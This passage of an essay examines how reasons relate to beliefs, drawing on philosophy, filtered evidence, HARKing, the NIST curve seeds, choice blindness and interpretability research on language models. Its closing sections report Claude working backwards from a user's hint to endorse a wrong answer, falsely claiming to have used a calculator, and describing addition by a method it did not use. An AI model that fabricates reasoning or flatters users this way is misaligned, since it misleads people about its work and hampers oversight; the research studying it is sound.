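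*The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation* (McCain, 2011) deals with such chains by requiring a reason to be a direct cause of the belief. A reason meets this requirement if changing it, while holding everything else fixed, would change the belief. If the man's leg is still scalded, removing Sylvia makes no difference to his belief that it hurts, so that belief isn't based on seeing her.

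The requirement has a drawback when inferences form a chain. Suppose a detective infers from a train ticket that a suspect was in Leeds, and from this that he could not have committed a murder in London. On McCain's account, her belief that he is innocent rests on his having been in Leeds but not on the ticket, although its justification still depends on the ticket. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye objects that a belief can rest on an earlier step in a chain of inference. Ye's view is more useful for a long derivation, since a reader wants to know whether the answer rests on the whole argument and not only on its last line.

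On the simplest counterfactual account, a belief is based on a reason if the person would not hold the belief without that reason. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a similar account, which requires the person to be disposed to revise or give up the belief if they lose the reason. If the witnesses admitted lying and the fingerprints turned out to be someone else's, the careful juror would change her mind and the prejudiced juror would not.

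The doxastic account requires only that the person think the reason is a good one for the belief. This has some appeal, because judging that the evidence supports a conclusion seems to be a way of taking the evidence into account. But the prejudiced juror might sincerely agree, if asked, that the fingerprints prove the man guilty, and on this view her belief would then be based on them.

In a more extreme example from the Encyclopedia, a cult leader convinces his follower Ezekiel that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It hardly follows that Ezekiel's belief that it is raining is now based on his belief in God.

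In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter defend a refined version, in which the person must regard her belief in the reason as supporting her belief in the conclusion. They use it to answer a case from the philosopher Ram Neta. Roderick, on his deathbed, learns that his one achievement was a failure. He thinks such a failure would show that his life was worthless, and he comes to believe that it was, but out of despair rather than by inference. Bondy and Carter reply that Roderick has not connected his two beliefs. But he could connect them while despair remained the only thing sustaining his belief that his life was worthless. Ezekiel could easily make the connection too.

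### Lehrer's lawyer

The best-known argument against the causal account uses a case that Keith Lehrer published in 1971. A lawyer defends a man accused of eight murders. The evidence shows that the man committed seven, and everyone assumes that he committed the eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and he concludes from a reading that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated but sound proof of this.

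He recognises that the proof works. But the crimes are so horrible that he badly wants to believe the killer of all eight victims has been caught, and the proof alone could not overcome this desire. He continues to believe his client is innocent only because of the cards.

Lehrer thought that the lawyer knows his client is innocent. If knowledge must be based on good reasons, and the proof is the lawyer's only good reason, then his belief must be based on the proof even though the proof plays no part in causing it. The doxastic account allows this, but the causal account does not. The simple counterfactual account also rules it out, because the lawyer would hold the belief without the proof.

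Marshall Swain tried to accommodate the lawyer with a more elaborate counterfactual. If the cards had played no part but the lawyer had still had both the proof and the belief, his desire to think his client guilty must have been absent, since it would have blocked the belief. The proof would then have caused the belief, and Swain counted this as enough for the belief to be based on the proof. Joseph Tolliver replied that this test counts too many beliefs as based on others. A student measures the length of a pendulum and calculates from it how long each swing takes. Tolliver argued that, by Swain's test, her belief about the length would also be based on her belief about the swing time, even though she worked out the swing time from the length.

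Others reject Lehrer's verdict. Alvin Goldman found it intuitively wrong to say that the lawyer knows, or even has a justified belief, if the cards alone determine what he believes. McCain agrees that the lawyer has good reasons but may have failed to use them.

Bondy and Carter answer with a simpler case. A lawyer has good evidence that her client is innocent and reasons through it skilfully, but brain scientists have made it impossible for such evidence to affect her belief about the client's innocence. Bondy and Carter think she has still drawn an inference and that her belief is plausibly justified. They don't insist that Lehrer's lawyer has knowledge, because he could easily have drawn a different card.

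Goldman's view is more convincing. If a colleague found a hole in the proof, Lehrer's lawyer would go on believing that his client is innocent, which suggests that the proof is not his reason for believing it. Even if Lehrer was right about justification, the lawyer could truthfully say only that his client is innocent and that he has a proof, not that the proof convinced him. That would be a claim about what caused his belief, which is the kind of claim that matters for retrofitted justification.

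### When either reason would have been enough

An effect is overdetermined when each of two causes is sufficient for it, and beliefs can be overdetermined too. The Encyclopedia explains overdetermination using a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle, which could stand on the corner legs alone or on the middle leg alone. For a belief, suppose a mother thinks her son did not steal a bicycle. She has seen film of him in another town at the time, which would have been enough to convince her. She also loves him, and would have believed him innocent without the film.

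On the simple counterfactual account, her belief is not based on the film, because she would hold it anyway. By the same test, it is not based on her love either, so the account implies that a belief with two supports has no basis.

McCain avoids this by considering what the person would believe without the other causes. If love no longer swayed the mother, she would believe in her son's innocence with the film but not without it, so her belief rests on the film. Lehrer's lawyer fails this test because he would stop believing without the cards. The Supreme Court's test in *Mt. Healthy* similarly depends on what the school board would have done without its unlawful motive, but McCain also requires that the good reason actually contribute to the belief. McCain thinks that suspect influences like the mother's love play some part in a large share of ordinary beliefs, so an account that disqualified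 all of them would leave very few beliefs justified.

### Good reasons used badly

Even a belief that rests on good reasons can be unjustified. Turri imagines two more jurors, who both know that the defendant had a motive, threatened the victim, was seen at the scene and left fingerprints on the weapon. Both conclude from these facts that he is guilty. But one of them relies on a reading of tea leaves to decide that the facts point to guilt, so her belief is unjustified.

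In another of Turri's cases, two men know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. Both conclude that the Spurs will win. One uses ordinary logic, while the other uses a rule that lets him infer anything from any two premises. Turri compares people like the second man to a carpenter who has the finest timber and tools but builds the deck badly.

### What started a belief and what keeps it going

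The reason someone forms a belief can differ from the reason they keep it. The Encyclopedia describes a reader who believes that every great poet is a revolutionary. Since Pablo Neruda was a revolutionary, the reader concludes that Neruda was a great poet. By the time he sees that this argument is invalid, he has learned that Neruda won the Nobel Prize and has come to think that only great poets win it. He never stops believing that Neruda was a great poet, but his reason has changed.

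McCain's account allows for this because it defines what a belief is based on at a particular time. A doctor may guess from a patient's face that he has appendicitis and then order a scan, which confirms it. If the scan alone would now be enough for her to keep the diagnosis, her belief is now based on good evidence, although it began as a guess.

Some philosophers give a belief's origin a larger role. Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia and cannot remember how they learned it, yet they seem justified. One explanation is that the belief is still based on whatever first produced it. *A historical theory of believing for reasons*, from Washington University in St. Louis, defends a theory of this general kind, defining believing for a reason in terms of the act of coming to believe. Such a theory would have to treat the switch to the Nobel Prize as a new act of coming to believe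 something the person already believed.

If reasons can take over in this way, an early answer does not by itself make the later reasons a sham. A model that would have answered B before writing anything may, by the end of its derivation, be answering B because of the derivation. Presenting the derivation as the origin of the answer would still be misleading, just as it would be misleading for the doctor to say she first suspected appendicitis when she saw the scan. But a patient deciding whether to have surgery has more reason to care what the diagnosis is based on now than what first suggested it.

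### Does B rest on the derivation?

To apply the causal account to the running example, a researcher has to vary the note and the derivation separately. Deleting the note and asking again changes both, because the model will also write a new derivation. Instead, the researcher can stop the model just before it answers, remove any line that already states B, and then change either the note or the derivation. The table shows how to read the results, assuming the model answers C when it has neither the note nor a sound derivation.

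| Note kept, derivation spoiled | Note removed, derivation kept | What B rests on |
|---|---|---|
| B | C | The note; the derivation is idle, like the lawyer's proof |
| B | B | Either one is enough, as with the mother's film and her love |
| C | B | The derivation, though the note may have shaped it |
| C | C | Both together |

A researcher using the simple counterfactual account would only spoil the derivation and check whether the model still concluded B. That test cannot distinguish the idle derivation in the first row from the sufficient one in the second.

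To apply the doxastic account, the researcher could ask the model whether the derivation is a good reason for B. A "yes" would be easy to get and would be weak evidence, since Ezekiel would say the same. The evidence would be stronger if the model also rejected bad derivations of B while the note was still there. Bondy mentions a further account, based on what people would say in defence of their beliefs if asked. The derivation is already what the model says in defence of B, so on that account the model could hardly misreport its basis for B.

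A historical theory requires evidence of what originally produced B, including what the model would have answered before the derivation began. Turri's cases suggest also changing a premise so that the steps lead to D. If the model still concludes B, it may be treating the steps as support for whatever the expert favours, much as the juror relied on her tea leaves.

### Doing without "belief"

All these accounts were written to describe people, who have beliefs. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, partly because philosophers disagree about what a belief is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts theories that identify beliefs with internal representations and theories that define them by behaviour. Even if beliefs are internal representations, a probe that finds B in a model's activations may not have found a belief, because minds that have beliefs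 also contain other representations, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) take the behavioural approach. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings, one of which was screening patients for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They then checked whether a single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all this and still deny that the models believe anything.

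They also had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. So written reasoning can affect what a model later reports, although this experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of other features, such as a confident tone.

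The tests in the table work without the word "belief". A researcher can say that the derivation helps to cause the output B and would be enough to produce it without the note, instead of saying that the model believes B on the basis of the derivation. This wording leaves out justification, since an output is not justified in the way a belief is. But a reader who checks the derivation and accepts B because of it has a justified belief, whatever caused the output. That is also why Reichenbach could recommend reconstructed arguments even if nobody had actually reasoned that way.

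In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing. In one experiment, a model suggested ways to make computer programs run faster and explained why they would work. Its explanations were right 41% of the time, but its suggestions succeeded 31 percentage points more often. In another experiment, on choosing the settings for training a machine-learning system, the model explained 90% of the problems correctly, but only 60% of its remedies worked. Chacón Sartori concedes that results from two domains can show that such gaps are possible but not how common they are.

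The gaps are not good evidence that basing is absent, at least in the ordinary sense. Someone who boils water to drive out evil spirits acts for a false reason and still avoids cholera. In one of Chacón Sartori's cases, the model recommended running several calculations at once, with the explanation that this would reduce delays in fetching data from memory. The program did run faster, but for a different reason. The model may still have made the recommendation because of its mistaken explanation. Testing this would require changing the explanation and checking whether the recommendation changed too.

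## How much an argument is worth when its conclusion was chosen first

When a reader has to take part of an argument on trust, how the writer came to argue for its conclusion affects how far it should change the reader's mind. Someone checking a proof doesn't need to know this, because they can check every step.

In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Certain signs, such as a blue stamp, are more common on boxes with diamonds. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer to sell it. The arguer first writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper. He then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and leaves out the signs that favour box A.

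Each of the arguer's statements may be true. But as *The Bottom Line* explains, once he has written his conclusion, no argument he adds above it can make it a more reliable guide to which box holds the diamond. If the owners of empty boxes hire arguers as often as the owners of full ones, conclusions like his are right half the time, however persuasive the arguments are.

*Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to the essay, stresses that people get their conclusions from somewhere, whether physics, a mother's advice or a Ouija board, and asks how reliable that source is. If the arguer had X-rayed box B before writing his conclusion, a buyer who knew this should believe him because of the X-ray, not the stamp.

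### Evidence that someone has selected

In a sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky asks what a buyer should do if the arguer may say only true things but can leave others out. LessWrong, the forum that hosts both essays, calls what the buyer hears "filtered evidence". The forum's *Filtered Evidence* defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports, or opposes, a hypothesis.

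Yudkowsky's example is a coin that lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how that person chose which flips to report.

The arithmetic supports him. If the speaker picked those three flips before looking at any results, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and the chance that it does is 89%. If the speaker always reports three heads whenever there are at least three, the chance is 59%, because even a coin that favours tails will usually produce three heads in ten flips. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is 6%.

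Courts deal with selective evidence by hearing two sides, on the theory that at least one side will have a motive to mention each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as a single curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but less well for questions with many sides. A reader can use the same method with a language model by asking for its best case for A, C and D as well as B. If all four cases are equally convincing, the case for B is no reason to favor B over the others.

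Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. People who care about a dispute usually already know the best arguments for their own side, so they have no reason to suppose that an opponent is hiding others. Selective reporting also doesn't change the facts reported, such as the blue stamp on box B.

### Putting numbers on it

Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and the reader has no idea which is right, so the probability of B is 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. The reader then sees a convincing case for B and updates using Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing such a case if B is true divided by the probability of seeing it if B is false.

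Suppose an open inquirer, who looks at the evidence before settling on an answer, produces a convincing case for a conclusion B with probability 0.7 if B is true and 0.1 if it is false. A skilled writer committed to arguing for B either way succeeds with probability 0.95 if B is true and 0.80 if it is false. With these invented figures, a convincing case multiplies the odds that B is true by 7 if the inquirer wrote it, but only by about 1.2 if the committed writer did.

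| Who wrote the convincing case for B | Probability if B is true | Probability if B is false | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open inquirer | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Committed writer | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.28 |
| Committed writer, and the case passed a check | 0.95 | 0.08 | 11.9 | 0.80 |
| Open inquirer, and the case passed the same check | 0.70 | 0.01 | 70 | 0.96 |

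The same text could justify a probability of 0.70 for B, or only 0.28 if the writer chose the conclusion first. A skilled writer committed to B would probably have made a convincing case even if B were false. An unconvincing case from that writer would be more informative, lowering the probability of B to about 0.08.

The check in the last two rows catches nine in ten false cases and passes all the sound ones. A case from the committed writer that passes is worth more than an unchecked case from the open inquirer. The two would be worth the same if the check caught only about 83% of the committed writer's false cases. When both writers' cases pass the same check, the open inquirer's is still worth more, because there were fewer false cases for the check to miss.

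Readers often don't know which kind of writer they are dealing with. If both kinds are equally likely, a convincing case for B raises the probability of B only to 0.38. The probability that the writer was committed also rises, from 0.50 to 0.77, because committed writers produce convincing cases for B far more often.

All this assumes that the writer's commitment to B is unrelated to whether B is true. Suppose instead that a model settles on an answer before writing anything, and that such answers are right 60% of the time. A reader who knows this should give B a 60% probability when the model picks it, and a convincing derivation written afterwards raises that only to 64%. Nearly all the reader's confidence should come from the model's record rather than the derivation.

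### Trying until something works

A writer can become good at defending false conclusions just by making many attempts. If a bad argument has a probability p of getting past a reader, the probability that at least one of n independent attempts gets past is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1, this probability is 0.52 for seven attempts and 0.88 for 20. About 15 attempts are enough to raise it from the open inquirer's 0.1 to the committed writer's 0.80.

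The reader sees only the attempt that worked. Someone can run this search in a few minutes, without lying or needing much skill, by asking a model for new arguments until they like one. One model's attempts tend to resemble each other, so they are not really independent and the inflation will be smaller than the formula implies. Still, a reader judging an argument should ask how many others the writer discarded.

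### Prediction and accommodation

Scientists have a similar problem when a theory fits results that its author had already seen. Philosophers call this accommodation, and they disagree about whether the same results would support the theory more strongly if the author had predicted them.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". In his view, how well evidence supports a theory depends only on the logical relation between them, regardless of which came first.

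An example from the philosopher Patrick Maher (1988) suggests that when a prediction was made affects how much we should trust it. A woman hands over a list of results for 100 coin tosses. The first 99 entries match what the coin did, and the last toss is still to come. The list fits those 99 tosses equally well whenever she wrote it. But nobody should trust her about the hundredth if she wrote the list after watching the 99, while almost anyone would bet on her forecast if she wrote it before the first toss.

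Roger White explains the difference in *The Epistemic Advantage of Prediction over Accommodation* (2003). When someone designs a theory to fit the data, that explains why it fits. If it fits data its author didn't have, we need another explanation, and a good one is that the author's way of choosing theories reliably leads to true ones. The successful prediction supports the theory indirectly, by showing that it was chosen by a reliable method.

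Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober reach a more limited conclusion in *Prediction versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). A curve with enough bends can pass through any ten data points, but it will fit the random errors in the measurements and probably miss the eleventh point, a problem called overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober compare Penny, who fits a curve to part of the data and predicts the rest, with Annie, who fits a curve to all of it. If nobody knows how either chose her curve, Penny's successful predictions are evidence that she did not overfit, while Annie's close fit is not evidence that she avoided it.

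But if we know that Annie used a sound method for penalising complicated curves, her fit is no longer suspicious, and her curve may well be better than Penny's because she used more data.

Keynes is right about a reader who has all the data and a full account of how the author chose the theory. Most readers have much less, so a successful prediction is useful to them because it is hard to fake. Whatever method Maher's forecaster used, betting on his prediction for the hundredth toss would still be a good idea.

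### Hypotheses written after the results

The psychologist Norbert Kerr named the scientific form of retrofitted justification in *HARKing* (1998). The term is short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and it means presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if the researcher had held it beforehand. Some researchers had learned to see this as good writing. In 1987, Daryl Bem advised young psychologists to write the article that made the most sense after they had seen the results, not the one they had planned.

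Suppose a researcher tests a useless treatment on 20 separate outcomes, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 64%. If the test for sleep comes out positive, she can write an introduction explaining why the treatment should help people sleep. A reader then sees one prediction and one successful test, and takes the risk of a false positive to be 5%. Kerr did not object to finding ideas in data, as long as researchers said they had done so.

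Preregistration is the usual remedy. Researchers publish a dated hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect or look at the data. This gives readers something like the half-written warrant application that Justice Marshall wanted in *Murray*. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large US government-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, 2 found one. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

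Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that preregistration does nothing to improve a poor theory and that a good theory doesn't need it. Researchers also depart from their plans. When Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) compared 27 preregistered psychology studies with their plans, they found that 25 had deviated, and nine of those disclosed none of their deviations.

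Mark Rubin goes further in *The Costs of HARKing* (2022), arguing that Kerr overlooked how much reviewers and readers can check, especially when researchers share their data and materials, and that nobody has shown that HARKing caused science's failed replications. This is a good reply when the shared material includes every outcome the researcher measured, because a reader can then count the 20 tests. It doesn't help a reader who sees only the sleep results. If the researcher had named sleep in a plan beforehand, that reader would know how many tries the researcher had, even though the plan couldn't make the theory about sleep any better.

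### The seeds of the elliptic-curve standards

For more than 20 years, cryptographers had a similar worry about numbers the NSA supplied. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the web, and its users rely on published curves. The standards at issue come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and their best-known curves have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, over whole numbers modulo a large prime. Changing b gives a different curve, and some curves are much easier to break than others.

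Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, explain why the standards included randomly chosen curves. In 1997 the public learned of a fast attack on one very rare class of curves. A standards committee wanted random curves because these were unlikely to belong to another special class with an undiscovered weakness. Testing candidates was still difficult, and the NSA offered to supply suitable ones.

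The NSA derived each b from a number called a seed, using the hash function SHA-1, to show that it had not simply picked special curves. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from a chosen output of a hash function to an input that produces it, so the NSA could not have started with a weak curve and found a seed to match. Anyone could also confirm that each published seed gave its curve.

But the NSA did not explain where the seeds came from. In 1999 Michael Scott pointed out on an internet forum that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could try a million seeds and publish one that worked. Bernstein and Lange's *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) calculates that if each curve is weak with probability ε, someone who can choose among N curves finds a weak one with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the same formula as for the bad arguments above.

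In *How to manipulate curve standards*, a satirical guide for saboteurs, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) showed how easy the search had become. As a stand-in for a real weakness, they looked for curves whose coefficient b began with BADA55EC, which happens about once in four billion tries. A cluster of 41 graphics cards found one, at the size of the most popular NIST curve, within seven hours. A saboteur could then publish the seed and pretend it was the first to pass the usual security tests.

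They also show how to justify choices that make the search faster. They replaced SHA-1 with Keccak, a newer hash function, and could give the respectable reason that Keccak had won an official competition and was much more secure. The switch also sped up the search because graphics cards could run Keccak on many seeds at once.

Scott's suggestion of taking b from the digits of pi is less safe than it sounds, even though nobody could suspect the digits themselves of having been rigged. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the public accepts many other constants as natural, including e, the square root of 2 and the sine of 1, and that there are many reasonable ways to turn a constant into a curve. By varying the constant and the method, they could generate more than a million curves, each with an innocent explanation.

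People had some reason to suspect the NSA. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, recalls that the agency did put a back door into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Koblitz and Menezes still thought a deliberately weak NIST curve was very implausible. If the NSA could break one in 2⁴⁰ of the apparently safe curves (about one in a trillion), it could have found one by trying about 2⁴⁸ seeds. But then about 2²⁰⁹ curves at the 256-bit size would be weak, and outside researchers would have had to miss that enormous class for decades.

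In 2017 Bernstein and Lange told Koblitz and Menezes about a technique that would work with a far smaller class of about 2⁶¹ weak curves. It would have required searching about 2⁷⁰ curves, which Koblitz and Menezes thought was almost certainly beyond the NSA in 1997.

The seeds' origin came to light in October 2026. They came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing his own version of the program. For the curve P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd that the program tried. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best story before the discovery was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

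This limits how much searching the NSA could have done. Even if it could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had about a billion options, or barely 30 bits of freedom by Valsorda's count. The technique from 2017 needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options.

The explanation is still incomplete. The program also produced suitable seeds that the NSA never published, including one just before the P-256 seed, and Valsorda found no good reason why they were left out. His allowance of 16 curves covers these seeds, so the limit holds whatever the reason was.

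A billion options would have been plenty to find a curve with the weakness Scott imagined, which affected one curve in a million. The clock readings cannot rule out that possibility, but the argument from Koblitz and Menezes makes it very unlikely, because the more common a weakness is, the harder it is to believe that every outside researcher has missed it.

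## Lying, rationalising and confabulating

Many people who supply reasons after reaching a conclusion don't know they are doing it, unlike a clever arguer hired to sell a box, who knows he wrote his conclusion first. Suppose a manager hires an applicant from her old school and tells colleagues that he had the most relevant experience, but the school made the difference. If she knows this and hides it, she is concealing a source, as federal agents do when they leave a secret tip out of a report. If she wanted him from the start, searched his CV for a good reason and talked herself into believing it, she is rationalising. If she never noticed that the school affected her, she is confabulating, which means giving a false account of her reasons without knowing it is false.

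The manager tells her colleagues the same thing in each case, and the applicant may have had the most experience. The cases differ in what she knows as she speaks. The line between rationalising and confabulating is blurred, because someone who has fully persuaded herself by rationalising is sincere too. But if a colleague had interrupted her halfway through the CV, before she had persuaded herself, she might have told the truth.

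### The stockings and the detergent

The best-known evidence that ordinary people misreport their reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling more than we can know* (1977). The two psychologists asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. A study of 378 people and four different nightgowns also found that people favoured the right.

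In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Across eight questions, the word pairs raised the frequency of the target answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, instead giving explanations like "My mother uses Tide". When the researchers suggested that the pairs had affected them, about a third agreed that they probably had. But for some questions nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of people who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs had probably influenced.

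Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as they would explain a stranger's, by picking a cause that sounds plausible. The researchers' own predictions about which influences would work were no better than the participants' reports.

Critics have mostly disputed the interpretation of the stocking study, not its results. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, points out that people can fail to report a reason they have access to. The shoppers didn't know that the researchers were comparing positions, and a weak answer may be a sensible response to an impossible question about identical stockings. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of making it. On that view, a shopper could correctly report that she chose the last pair because it felt smoother, without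 knowing that it felt smoother because she handled it last.

This is a good objection to the claim that the shoppers invented their reasons, but a weaker defence of their denials, since position did affect their choices. A shopper's report may describe the reasoning correctly and still miss what decided the outcome, like a derivation in which an expert's note influenced one doubtful step.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

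Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, designed an experiment in which some of the reasons people gave for their choices had to be false. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including people who mentioned a swap in a later interview raised the figure to at most 26%. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness.

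Some people justified their choice with a feature found only in the face they hadn't chosen. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the woman's smile when the face now in front of them looked solemn. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of real and swapped choices, so a listener couldn't have told them apart by how sincere they sounded.

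Later experiments repeated the result and showed that it depends on the setting. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even with jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), ran a computer version and staged a software crash partway through. When an actor playing the experimenter fixed the crash confidently, 11% of people reported the next swap, compared with 44% when he fumbled. The difference had largely faded by the following swap.

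People might also notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a computer. They objected to 56% of the swaps. When they later saw a sheet showing every pair, they picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Of the ten people who had never objected, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. People's pupils also widened, a sign of surprise, at swaps they did not mention.

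Over two experiments, the researchers estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they let pass, but most of those came from the colour photographs. With faces, as in the original study, 23 people picked out only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. The memory test was less reliable for faces, because people failed to pick out nearly half of the swaps they had objected to aloud. After a rough correction for these misses and for wrong guesses, people seem to have noticed about half of the face swaps they let pass.

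In choice blindness, therefore, some people are probably sincerely explaining a choice they never made, while others know that something is wrong and politely play along. If someone praises a feature that only the wrong face has, we still can't tell which they are doing, since a person playing along would do the same.

### Learning from one's own behaviour

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defends rationalising as a way of learning. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms, which can contain useful information that the person has never put into words. For example, a baby crawls to a ledge and pulls back by instinct. If she then assumes she did this for a reason, she can conclude that heights are dangerous, which is true and which she can use in later planning. Cushman calls the rationalisation a "useful fiction" because the baby had no such belief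 when she pulled back.

The argument works only if the instinct or habit is a good guide. Cushman accepts that if every action came from either sound reasoning or plain error, rationalising would only spread mistakes. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), a reply to Cushman, argues that whether rationalising helps depends on the domain, so he goes too far when he claims that it is mostly right on average.

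Stafford doubts that the effects are large. In one study that Cushman cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen one holiday destination over another, and people came to like the supposed choice more. By Stafford's reading, the largest shift was about 0.07 points on a six-point scale.

The objection about domains is convincing. Natural selection has long tested the instinct to avoid ledges, but nothing comparable has tested a manager's preference for her old school. Cushman is also defending only the new belief, not the story about where it came from. A child who said "I pulled back because I knew that heights were dangerous" would be right that heights are dangerous but wrong about why she pulled back. Likewise, a model's quick answer may draw on real knowledge that its later reasoning makes explicit. That reasoning would be worth reading, but not as an account of how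 the model reached its answer.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can add 36 and 59. Barez and colleagues recount that when a user asks how it did so, it describes using the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the model computes the sum differently. One part of the computation estimates the sum roughly, while another recognises that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. The model's account is partly right, since a schoolchild also has to know that 6 and 9 make 15, but it leaves out the rough estimate.

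One plausible explanation is that the model learned to add separately from learning to describe addition. Its training text contains many explanations of how to carry a 1, but training didn't require the model's method to match them. Like Nisbett and Wilson's students, it gives the explanation anyone would give.

The evidence for what happens inside the model comes from an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between a prompt and one token of the output. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a substitute model that is easier to interpret and imitates much of the original's computation using 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally, and many match a recognisable idea, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. The researchers calculate how strongly each active feature affects later ones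 and the output, then remove the weak links and group similar features by hand. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by suppressing or replacing features in the original. When they replaced Texas with California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also tested the feature for 6 and 9 on an academic citation, where the model added a journal's volume number, 36, to 1959 to get the year 1995. Replacing that feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the year to 1998.

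### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude a problem that required it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and gotten 4. Claude wrote out a solution in which the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and agreed with the user. The true cosine is about 0.755.

In the graph, features for the 4 in the hint and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 combine to produce 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Suppressing these features in the original model made it less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the number in the hint, Claude wrote a solution that led to the new number.

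For comparison, they gave Claude a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which it can calculate. The graph showed Claude working forwards from the square root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the hint suggested. In another version of the cosine problem, with no hint, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of real calculation. The researchers call this "bullshitting", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of it in order to avoid it.

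In the hinted problem, the model retrofitted only one step of the solution. It may well have got its final 4 by multiplying 0.8 by 5. A researcher who changed the written 0.8 to 0.6 might then see the answer change to 3 and conclude that the reasoning was genuine, even though this test doesn't show where the 0.8 came from.

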